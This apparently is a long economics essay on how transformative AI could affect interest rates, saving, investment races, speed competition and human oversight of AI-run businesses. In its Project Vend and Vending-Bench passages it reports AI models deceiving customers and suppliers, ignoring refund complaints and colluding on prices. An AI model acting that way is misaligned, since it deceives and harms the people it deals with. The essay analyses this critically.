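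In a simple model, such a fall means that investors expect slower growth in consumption or think an extreme outcome is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations consistent with faster growth. AI might enrich people who save a lot and want safe bonds, or improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. It might also shift wealth towards people with risky assets, so that the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered rates by a tenth of a percentage point, the total fall would be 3 points. Rates have instead risen, so the effect must fade or other forces must outweigh it. A low interest rate is therefore weaker evidence against transformative AI than Chow and colleagues' argument implies.

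### Saving for a share of the machines

People who expect to get rich whatever they do have less reason to save. But if automation will end their wages, they may want to own as much as possible before it arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all human labour at an unknown date and productivity growth jumps to 30 percent a year. AI then supplies the same total amount of labour as humans did, and households receive shares of it according to their wealth on that date.

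The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At λ = 0 every household gets the same share, so none loses anything to automation. At λ = 1 a household with twice its neighbour's wealth gets twice as much AI labour, and at λ = 2 it gets four times as much. Maresca takes the likely arrival dates from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Metaculus users, and calculates interest rates in the first year after households start to expect automation.

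| Forecast of arrival | Role of wealth | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | none (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | proportional (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | none (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | proportional (λ = 1) | 16.3% | 12.5% |

When wealth affects a household's share of future AI labour, households save about 80 percent of output. This saving lowers the return that machines earn in production, but the interest rate on loans rises because lenders want compensation for giving up the claim on future AI labour that comes with owning a machine. The households in the model are identical, so they all save more and nobody's share increases. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since they would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

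The 30-year real rate of about 3 percent is well below the model's lowest 30-year rate, so people evidently aren't behaving as the model describes. Most probably don't expect automation as soon as the forecasters do, and Maresca admits that the saving rates are extreme.

The most important assumption is that the amount of AI labour is fixed. If companies can build more robots, someone who owns few at the start can still buy some later. Even then, people have some reason to race for early ownership, because starting wealth matters much more once they can no longer save from wages.

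### Booms that leave machines behind

Overly high expectations may also lead investors to build too much. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that even a temporary overvaluation can permanently change the economy. In the model, AI does work that people used to do, which shifts income towards capitalists. As capitalists get richer, they want to save more and accept a lower long-run interest rate.

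Investors require a return of ρ/(1 + θW), where W is their wealth, θ is the strength of their wish to accumulate it, and ρ is the return they would require without that wish. If ρ is 5 percent and θW is ¼, they require 4 percent. If their wealth grows fourfold, θW rises to 1 and they accept 2.5 percent. Suppose AI data centres earn 3 percent after depreciation. Nobody would pay what they cost to build at the lower level of wealth, but they are a good investment at the higher level. The economy can therefore settle with few data centres or with many, and investors who price everything correctly will never move it from few to many.

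Temporary optimism can leave an economy with a lasting increase in capital. Investors who overestimate returns bid up the price of capital and build more, and interest rates rise during the boom. If they learn their mistake after building enough, the price of capital falls but the larger stock remains, with higher wages and a lower interest rate than before the boom. If they learn it too soon, the economy returns to where it started. In the successful case, workers gain even though their share of income falls, while the capitalists who financed the boom lose from the fall in prices.

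In this way, rapid change can shorten investment horizons at first and lengthen them afterwards. The long-run interest rate is low because growth stops once the economy reaches its new level. If growth continued, as in the AK model, the rate would stay high under the Ramsey rule. The lasting benefit also depends on what investors build. Buildings and power lines could last for decades after the optimism ends, but chips may be obsolete before investors learn they were wrong, and replacing them would require continued spending.

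### The commitments of AI companies

The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment, buildings and other capital in 2025, and *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites forecasts of roughly twice that for 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless they expect profits to grow in proportion. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter infer that the firms expect high but very uncertain GDP growth. Such expectations may be easier to reconcile with a 3 percent interest rate than they seem, because uncertainty lowers the rate in the extended Ramsey formula.

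Such firms' reported profits depend partly on how long they assume their chips will last. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly over six years. After three years, its accounts value them at $5 billion. If the price of computing power has halved every 18 months, the company could replace them for $2.5 billion, and it has overstated its profits by $2.5 billion. The chips could be worth more than their replacement price if computing power is so scarce that customers will rent even old chips.

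A company can avoid owning ageing chips by renting computing power for short periods, but it then has to pay the going market price. A long contract secures the supply but commits the company to years of payments.

Suppose an AI company has revenue of $20 billion a quarter and has promised to spend $1 trillion on computing. If revenue stayed the same, the company would take more than 12 years to earn that much. If revenue grew 10 percent a quarter, it would take less than five years, and at 40 percent, a little over two. That revenue must also cover other costs, so the promise is a large bet on continued growth.

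Such long commitments can be compatible with the idea that rapid change shortens horizons, because fixed payments become easier to bear when a company grows quickly. A company that can earn 5 percent a year on its money has to set aside $78 billion today to pay $100 billion in five years, while one that can earn 50 percent needs only $13 billion. Suppliers want long commitments because a data centre or power station takes years to build and much longer to pay for itself. If growth disappoints, the customer still has to pay, and if the contract is for particular chips, it may be paying for machines that nobody else wants.

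Lenders take less risk than shareholders but give up most of the gain when returns are high. Suppose a saver lends an AI company $100 for twenty years at a real interest rate of 3 percent, and the company earns a real return of 30 percent a year on the money. The saver receives $181, and the company keeps about $18,800. Even a saver with a discount rate of zero who holds only bonds could therefore be financing owners whose wealth grows much faster than their own. If the investment fails, however, bondholders have a claim on the company's remaining assets before shareholders do.

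## When faster actors beat slower ones

A saver can earn a fast-growing company's returns without making quick decisions, but the company's rivals may reach its customers and suppliers first. A faster actor can take an opportunity before anyone else, make more attempts in the same time, or react to a rival's move before the rival can adjust. The long-run value of speed depends on whether each gain leads to further gains.

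### What speed can win

Suppose two firms each have $1 million, and the faster one wins a contract that pays another $1 million, making it twice as rich. If both firms then earn 30 percent a year, it will still be twice as rich in fifty years, because the contract increased its wealth but not its growth rate. If the prize is instead a mine worth $1 million that also raises the winner's return to 35 percent, the faster firm will be more than four times as rich after 20 years. The winner's relative lead keeps growing when the prize improves later returns and rivals can't copy it or buy something equally good.

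The value of extra attempts depends on whether they build on each other. Suppose a firm tries unrelated product ideas worth $1 million on average, and each further million of value makes an idea 63 percent rarer. The best of ten ideas is then worth about $2.9 million on average, and the best of a thousand about $7.5 million, which is less than three times as much for a hundred times as many attempts. But if each attempt improves the same process by 1 percent, ten attempts improve it by about 10 percent and a thousand improve it about 21,000-fold. Real processes reach their limits long before that, but speed still helps more when each result is the starting point for the next, as in much research.

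Fast reactions matter when one actor's gain is another's loss. Suppose one shop sets its prices every Monday and its neighbour can change its own every hour. If the slow shop cuts a price to $10, the fast one can charge $9.99 by lunchtime and keep the customers for the rest of the week. The following Monday they start again from the same position, so the advantage compounds only if the slow shop runs out of money or the fast one invests its profits better.

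The slow shop may also stop cutting prices, since it gains nothing by doing so, and customers then pay more at both shops. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which began using such algorithms in 2017.

### Races on stock exchanges

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is the best-measured example of competition on speed. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) describes how Spread Networks invested $300 million in 2010 to lay a cable between New York and Chicago. The cable cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but faster links soon made it obsolete.

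The cable between Chicago and New York was valuable because nearly the same asset trades in both cities. Traders in Chicago buy futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, while traders in New York buy shares in a fund that tracks it. When one price moves, the other is briefly out of date, and the first trader to notice can profit from the gap. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that as traders competed to be faster, the median gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit per gap stayed about the same.

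Firms can profit by reacting first to public news because exchanges process orders one at a time. When news arrives, a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at posted prices, has to withdraw its old price before other firms trade at it. If the market maker is one of N equally fast firms reacting at once, it loses this race (N − 1)/N of the time. With ten firms, it loses nine times out of ten, even though they all saw the news at the same moment. The market maker covers these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors end up paying for them.

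*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included orders that arrived too late to succeed, which earlier researchers had not seen. Shares in the average large company had 537 races a day, and the winner was usually ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2. Races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares, and six firms won 82 percent of the races.

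Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in these races worldwide, in shares alone. This is a lot of money for a few trading firms, but only about a thousandth of a percent of the world's productive capital, which Davidson puts at $400 trillion. The firms can't greatly increase their share of the world's wealth by getting faster at these races, because the amount at stake doesn't grow with their speed.

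Slow investors also lose very little if they trade rarely. The races cost them about $50 for every $1 million they trade. Someone who trades the value of their whole portfolio once a year loses about 0.005 percent of it, while someone who trades that much every working day loses more than 1 percent a year.

### Private profit and social waste

In Budish's model, firms keep spending on speed until the cost equals the expected winnings. Investors pay for all of this spending, and in return prices adjust a few milliseconds sooner, far too little time to affect anyone's decision about what to build. A firm that doesn't race saves the money but loses to those that do. Other races bring real benefits. For example, patients gain if competition between drug companies produces a treatment a year earlier.

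Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all in an auction at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would have an advantage only for news that arrived in the last 10 microseconds before each auction, or one ten-thousandth of the period. If several firms saw such news, they would have to outbid each other for any offer still at the old price, which would push the price towards the new value. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races to trade on news first would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 percent.

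Taiwan's stock exchange provided a test in reverse when it switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading in March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest companies with similar ones in South Korea, to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic. Trading costs rose overall, as the theory predicts, mainly because market makers lost more to better-timed trades. In less heavily traded shares, other savings offset the increase. Prices became more accurate by some measures and less accurate by others.

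Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) argues instead that continuous trading lowers costs and makes prices more stable. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with an interest in continuous markets, and the comparison with South Korea seems to be the better evidence on costs. But the results for less actively traded shares suggest that auctions wouldn't help every market equally.

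The Taiwanese switch also increased trading volume, from which exchanges earn much of their revenue. American exchanges also earn more than $1 billion a year from selling speed technology. Budish thinks an exchange that introduced frequent auctions would attract customers, but its rivals would copy it, and competition would then eliminate the profits. The exchanges may therefore all prefer to keep the race going, though he thinks a modest push from regulators could be enough to change this.

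Similar races could develop outside finance. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI assistants to negotiate for their users at increasingly high frequencies. Some of the extra computing would help the assistants find deals that suit both sides, but the rest might only change which side gets the better terms. The paper cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better terms for their users.

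### Waiting for approval

Being faster is of limited use to an AI that has to wait for a person. Suppose an AI takes one hour to do a piece of work and a person takes eight hours to review it, for a total of nine hours. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the total falls to 8.01 hours, a speedup of only 12 percent. Even an infinitely fast AI would give a speedup of only 12.5 percent. A shortage of computing power for experiments limits how much AI research can speed up in the same way.

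| Time for review, with the faster AI | Time for the whole job | Speed compared with the original nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8.01 hours | 1.12 times |
| 4 hours | 4.01 hours | 2.2 times |
| 1 hour | 1.01 hours | 8.9 times |
| none | 36 seconds | 900 times |

A firm that reviews every step of its work could hire more reviewers and do many jobs at once. This works for unrelated jobs, such as checking insurance claims, but not when each decision depends on the one before. If each review takes eight hours, the firm can take three steps a day, while an unsupervised rival could take 2,400.

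The incentive to drop human review grows as AI gets faster. Eight hours of review adds little delay to a task that takes the AI a hundred hours, but it accounts for nearly all the delay once the AI needs only 36 seconds. A competitor that skips the review can then finish the work the same morning.

### What skipping review costs

Suppose the review costs $400 in wages, the AI makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of jobs, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of these. The review prevents 0.016 mistakes per job, so it pays for itself if a mistake costs the firm more than $25,000. If the delay also loses the firm $1,000 of business to a faster rival, the threshold rises to $87,500. Competition therefore makes it profitable to skip the review when a mistake costs between $25,000 and $87,500, even though the AI is no more reliable than before.

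Firms also ignore costs that fall on others. Suppose a mistake does $100,000 of harm but the firm bears only $20,000 of it. A $400 review that prevents an average of $1,600 of harm per job then saves the firm only $320, so the firm would skip the review even without a faster rival.

Frequent decisions also bring rare disasters sooner. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bankrupting the firm, a firm making three decisions a day lasts about nine years on average, and one making 2,400 a day lasts about four days. This assumes the reviewer never prevents a disaster, so the true difference could be larger. Reckless firms may eventually lose out to competitors, but their customers and suppliers can lose money first.

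Finance has had failures of this kind. In 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading. Budish notes that fast trading programs have to give up some error-checking to gain speed, so a careful firm can lose to faster rivals.

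Tomašev and colleagues think people will often be unable to oversee such systems in real time, and recommend setting limits in advance. Suppose a firm lets its AI make any purchase under $1,000 and sends the rest, 5 percent of purchases, for eight hours of review each. The average decision then takes 0.41 hours instead of nine, which is 22 times faster. But a limit on purchase size only works if the dangerous decisions are large. Knight Capital's losses came from a great many orders, so a firm would also need to cap total spending.

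### Businesses run by AI

People can safely stop reviewing an AI's decisions only if those decisions are good enough. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a month in 2025 when the company's model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. People from Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market, stocked the shelves, while Claude chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Claude could have avoided all these mistakes by checking more carefully, and working faster wouldn't have helped.

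Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models ran the business, though a person still checked every purchase. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claude research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but the answers were more realistic.

A fast AI reviewer is not a full substitute for a human one, at least if it tends to make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI manager, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee asked to fix a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, the shopkeeper and manager both agreed, until another employee told them that American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper and manager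 ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

Simulations make it easier to compare models. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 test, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with unreliable suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average final balance over five runs. Futurism reported the results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and TechFeed reported the record that Claude Opus 5 set in July. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* provides the human figure, which is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong strategy could earn, because nobody has reported a person playing the full year.

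| Who runs the machine | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 |

The best of these results is about 18 percent of the human estimate, but about 40 percent higher than the best result from five months earlier. Some of the money came from conduct that could drive away a real business's customers or lead to legal action. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival bids to pressure suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

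Andon Labs also had models compete directly, with vending machines in the same place and the ability to email each other. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models started coordinating prices, and that Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. One contest is too little evidence to tell whether this helped Sol win.

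Results from real shops are mixed. Luna, the AI that manages Andon Market, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten its own lateness policy (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's September account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports better business at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs gave to another AI agent, at least in its first two weeks, though many of those customers may have come out of curiosity about an AI-run café.

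A shop is an unfavourable test of speed, because stock takes days to arrive and customers rarely mind waiting a minute for an answer. These experiments suggest that AI can already run a simple business continuously but not yet well, and that removing all human checks today would mostly lead a firm to make mistakes sooner. The rate of improvement on Vending-Bench suggests this could change quickly.

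### Fast minds and patience

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson works out in unusual detail what very fast minds would do to an economy. He imagines that engineers can scan human brains and run them on computers as emulations, or ems. A faster computer runs the same mind faster, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson's typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person, so it experiences almost three years in a day.

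To an em (an emulated human mind) running 1,000 times faster than a person, the 13-millisecond round trip between New York and Chicago would feel like 13 seconds, and an eight-hour human review would feel like 11 months. Ems would therefore have strong reasons to work close to each other and avoid waiting for people. Hanson expects their economy to double about every month, but a month would feel like 83 years to a typical em, so it would experience growth of less than 1 percent per subjective year.

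This makes it less likely that fast minds will end up with the wealth. If an em discounts the future by 1 percent for each year it experiences, it discounts by 1,000 percent per calendar year. A benefit one calendar year away is then worth about 1/22,000 as much to it as the same benefit now. If it earns 30 percent a year and values each doubling of its consumption equally (η = 1), its wealth halves every 26 days. The em wouldn't feel reckless, because it experiences those 26 days as 71 years. An ordinary person who has the same return and η but discounts the future by 1 percent per calendar year sees their wealth grow by 29 percent a year.

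Even if capital doubled every month, a return of about 830 percent a year, the em would still spend its capital faster than it grew. To save as much as the ordinary person, it would need a discount rate of 0.001 percent per year of experience. Running a mind faster raises its discount rate per calendar year in proportion, so competition among fast owners would favour those with almost no impatience.

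But fast minds may not discount the future according to the time they experience. People discount partly because they expect to age and die, which an em could avoid. Other reasons, such as the risk of war or confiscation, depend mostly on calendar time. A discount rate of zero also stays at zero however fast the mind runs. The experiments on language models described earlier don't show whether an AI would discount by calendar time or experienced time, because they offered sums of money after calendar delays and didn't vary the models' speed.

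The mind that makes the decisions also doesn't have to own the wealth. A patient fund could hire fast managers and keep its own rule for how much to spend. It would have to make sure they used its discount rate, not their own. A manager who discounted at 1,000 percent a year, compounded continuously, would turn down an investment that doubled the fund's money in a month, because the manager would value the doubled sum at only 87 percent of the original sum today.

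Minds could also run slowly, and Hanson expects many ems to do so in retirement because it is cheap. An em that ran at a thousandth of human speed and discounted by 1 percent per year of experience would discount by only 0.001 percent per calendar year, making it more patient than almost any human saver. It could hire fast managers, but spending one subjective hour checking their accounts would take almost six calendar weeks, during which a typical em would experience 114 years.

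## Whether competition favours agents that value only growth

A patient fund can hire fast managers and still decide how much to spend. If machines do all the work and faithfully serve their owners' values, every owner can do the same. An owner who wants to consume, rest or look after other people might still lose ground to one who only wants to expand, since the second owner has nothing else to spend money on. How much the first owner loses depends largely on which of these aims they can postpone.

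### Labour, values and what people value

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who analysed the problem in 2025, distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things people value. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard provides the labour, the parents provide the values, and the children are what they value. If the parents replace the guard with a robot, only the labour changes. Human values could therefore continue to shape the world after human labour becomes worthless.

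Carlsmith also distinguishes two disadvantages of having good aims. The first is that it may be hard to make an AI pursue them at all, for example because clicks are easier to measure than well-being. Faithful AI would remove this disadvantage. The second comes from the aims themselves. A company that refuses to deceive its customers gives up some income, however well its AI understands the rule.

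### Copying a rival's strategy

The main reason for optimism is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that actors with other values can copy any strategy one actor uses to gain long-run influence. The name comes from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

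In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI, building on an argument by another researcher, Jessica Taylor. Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and AI systems with different aims control 1 percent. People could form 99 groups, each as rich as the AI systems, and each group could copy exactly what the AI systems do. All 100 players would then be in the same position, so each should end up with 1 percent of the influence on average, and people together with 99 percent. If the contest ended with a single winner, there would be a 99 percent chance that it was one of the human groups. People could do better still by joining forces.

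The argument works for forms of influence that are useful for many purposes, such as money, land or computing power. Someone who wants a world full of paper clips and someone who wants a world full of happy people both need power stations first, so they can behave identically for decades before they start building different things.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi attributes a similar argument to the researcher Carl Shulman. Groups whose values put them at a disadvantage could at first compete as hard as anyone, then act on those values once they were safe from their rivals. Selection for saving removes people who insist on consuming now, but not those willing to consume later.

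Most people aren't willing to wait that long, though. Christiano suggested in his post that if people care less about the distant future than AI systems do, the AI systems may gain a one-time advantage, but people can still copy their strategies. In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Suppose people invest a tenth of their wealth for the long run and consume the rest, while the AI systems invest everything. If people start with 99 percent of the wealth, they still end up with 91 percent of what the two sides invest. If they start with half, they end up with 9 percent.

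Dai also argued that a faithful assistant might defer to people's mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that owners needn't understand the strategy. Instead of telling an AI to start a car company, they could tell it to make money and make sure they stay in control of it. His answer seems right if AI is as faithful as the argument supposes. Christiano still worried that people might hand their resources to an AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, but that would be a loss of control, not a disadvantage caused by their values.

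### Races nobody wants, and agents who want them

Suppose two owners have $100 billion each, and each spends $40 billion on weapons without gaining an advantage over the other. If each had spent $10 billion, the balance would be the same and each would have $30 billion more for other things. Both would prefer that, but neither dares to cut spending alone. Carlsmith thinks better technology for making and enforcing agreements could prevent many races of this kind.

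An agreement to limit wasteful expansion doesn't help if one side values expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that consumes resources only to spread. He calls it a locust, though he came to regret the word because it makes such agents sound like pests. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An agent that wants to make paper clips would gladly agree not to do this, because it wants the galaxy for paper clips, but a locust has no other use for the galaxy and so no reason to agree.

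Even agents that value only growth may be willing to agree to limits on competition. An agent that wants to occupy as much space as possible could accept a treaty that gave it more territory than it expected to win by racing. Only an agent that values burning resources for its own sake would have nothing to gain from such a treaty.

Agents that value only growth could also appear without anyone designing them. If a fund replaces its slowest-growing AI managers every year, it may gradually select managers that want growth for its own sake. Faithful AI would have to resist this selection pressure as well as understand its owner's wishes.

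### What other aims cost

Suppose an owner and a pure expander each start with $100 billion, and the expander's wealth grows 30 percent a year, compounded continuously. The table shows the owner's wealth as a share of the expander's under several commitments. The costs of these commitments are illustrative.

| Owner's commitment | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Postpones all consumption | 100% | 100% |
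| Spends $1 billion a year on vulnerable people | 97% | 97% |
| Stops growing for one year to reflect | 74% | 74% |
| Follows moral rules that cost half a percentage point of growth | 95% | 78% |
| Checks the values of new AI systems, at a cost of one point of growth | 90% | 61% |

Looking after people costs little in this example because the bill doesn't grow with the owner's wealth. Spending a billion dollars a year forever is equivalent to paying $3.3 billion at the start if money earns 30 percent a year, but $20 billion if it earns 5 percent, so fast growth makes care cheaper. But a rival might threaten the people. Human bodies are fragile, and defending them will cost the owner more as the attacker gets richer.

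Owners who pause to reflect lose much growth only if everything else stops too. They can take a year to consider what they want while their machines keep building factories. Waiting is harder when a choice can't be undone, such as what instructions to put on a spacecraft that nobody can recall. Carlsmith points out that an agent might even gain by not reflecting, because reflecting would lead it to abandon a profitable but cruel strategy.

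Moral rules can't be postponed the way consumption can. Someone who objects to suffering can't make up for causing it by stopping later. If the rules reduce growth, even slightly, the loss compounds. But they might also raise growth, since people are more willing to trade with and lend to someone who doesn't cheat, and rivals with bad aims may have rules that slow their own growth. The success of liberal economies offers some encouragement, but Carlsmith notes that a century of it covers only a small sample of the political systems that could exist.

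The effort of keeping values stable seems the hardest disadvantage to dismiss. Values are easy to copy accurately, because computers can compare several copies of a file and correct any errors. Assadi adds that AI systems needn't age or die, and that an owner could reset any whose goals had changed. But an owner who wants to keep growing will also need new and more capable systems, and checking the actual goals of such a system is much harder than checking a file. An owner who doesn't care what its successors value doesn't need to check.

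Skipping the checks is still a bad idea for an owner who cares what the wealth is used for. Suppose 2 percent of an unchecked owner's wealth passes each year to systems with different aims. After 50 years, the careless owner's machines have as much wealth as the expander's, but only 37 percent of it still serves the original aims. The careful owner in the table has 61 percent as much wealth as the expander. Competition can therefore favour the careless owner's machines, even though every owner who cared about the outcome would have done better to check.

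### Changes that nobody chooses

Nick Bostrom made a more pessimistic version of this argument in 2004. He imagined intelligent life that kept becoming more capable while evolution eliminated everything people care about. Digital minds that never played or rested might displace those that did. Minds might also hand over more of their thinking to specialised programs, until nobody conscious was left. Bostrom argued that in some circumstances only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this, by changing which kinds of mind prosper.

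The loss of consciousness is the most speculative step in the argument. Carlsmith suggests that any mind able to model itself and the world might be conscious. If so, competition would preserve consciousness, because even agents that value only growth would need such minds to build spaceships and solve new problems. It is harder to see why competition would preserve joy or kindness to the weak.

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, which meant giving up the way of life they wanted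 to keep.

Many modern practices seem to be a competitive disadvantage. Assadi cites the strict regulation of nuclear power, which is generally safer than fossil fuels. He gives two reasons not to take much comfort from the survival of such practices. People now live far above subsistence and can afford inefficient choices, but population growth could eventually use up the surplus if output stopped growing. Technology also changes too fast for the institutions best suited to any one level of technology to spread everywhere, but selection would have more time to work if progress slowed.

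Competition could also do lasting damage by changing what the winners want. If it made the world's decision-makers value only growth, a later agreement to stop competing would just preserve that preference.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Space is the clearest case for a long race, because its resources are enormous and nobody owns them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who spread between "oases" such as stars. A colony grows for a while, then launches seeds towards other oases. The first seed to arrive at an oasis keeps it, since nobody can enforce property rights on travellers moving at close to the speed of light.

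Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches and A the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip. At the frontier, where there are still plenty of free oases, each colony founds N/A new ones on average. If N/A were 10, some colonies could leave earlier with fewer seeds, still found more than one new colony each, and pull ahead of the rest. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This goes on until

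N/A = 1,

at which point colonists can't go any faster without dying out. The model selects the strategy with the highest average speed x/T, where x is the distance between a colony and its successor and T is the time between their foundings.

In this model, colonists at the frontier use almost everything to keep moving, whatever their ancestors wanted. They also put great effort into making seeds tough. If the risk per mile is constant and one seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving that risk raises the odds to one in a million, and halving it again raises them to one in a thousand. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but mostly leaves the slow-burning trunks. Resources that support only slow growth would remain, and few colonists would stay behind to use them.

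The result requires colonists with varied or changeable values, colonies that act independently, and enough generations for selection to work. Hanson says little about property rights and other forms of coordination, or about slower waves of colonists who might come later for the resources the first wave left behind.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that the fire would burn so much. An advanced civilisation could send probes directly to distant galaxies, with few stops and therefore few generations. If it makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, their speed is

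v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. Using half the mass as fuel gives 87 percent of the speed of light, and using nine-tenths gives 99.5 percent. The extra fuel raises the speed by only 15 percent, and collisions with dust and radiation limit it further. Sandberg concludes that even very fast expansion would use only a small part of the resources it could reach.

Small differences in speed can still decide who reaches a galaxy first. Over a billion light years, the faster probe arrives about 150 million years earlier. But early in the race, an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has nearly as much reason to burn fuel as one that values only growth. Both would burn nine-tenths of one galaxy to secure ten others, though only the second would do so to secure half a galaxy on average. Such wasteful cases become more common towards the end of the race, when few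 unclaimed galaxies remain. The race ends because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

Having values other than growth would barely slow an agent in a race to settle space. If carrying instructions for what to do after the race slowed a ship by one part in a trillion, then after 10 billion light years it would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Random accidents along the way would matter far more than this delay.

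In Sandberg's model, however, a small handicap at the start can be decisive. If two groups set off from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send the same probes to the same destinations slightly faster and take everything. A group with 49 percent of the resources might then get nothing, instead of the 49 percent it would get under the symmetry argument. On this view, losing 5 percent of one's wealth by following moral rules before the race could be a disaster, unless both groups had already reached the speed limit or agreed to share.

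Rushing isn't always the fastest strategy, though. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A weaker group would take 361 years by the direct route, but it can arrive after 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. To win, it must gather for at least 7 years but no more than 40, after which the other group is too far ahead. The richer group could have done the same, so the advantage in this example comes from investing before expanding, not from holding particular values.

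Sandberg also warns that early conflicts or bad rules could still cause enormous waste, because groups that are far apart can no longer enforce an agreement. He cites an argument that resources are worth far more in the distant future, so using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30.

### Government, agreement or defence

Hanson (2008) writes that which kinds of descendants prevail depends partly on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. Independent groups could agree to ban them. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that people could safely ignore their rivals.

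No government has ruled the whole world, and Assadi notes that even one that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny part of the time the Earth has left. A world government would also need a great deal of power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locusts, but he worries that a government able to enforce them could become a tyranny or stop people from experimenting.

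People sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved over one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Assadi suggests that states could secure larger agreements by depositing money that they would lose if they cheated, or by jointly building machines to enforce the terms.

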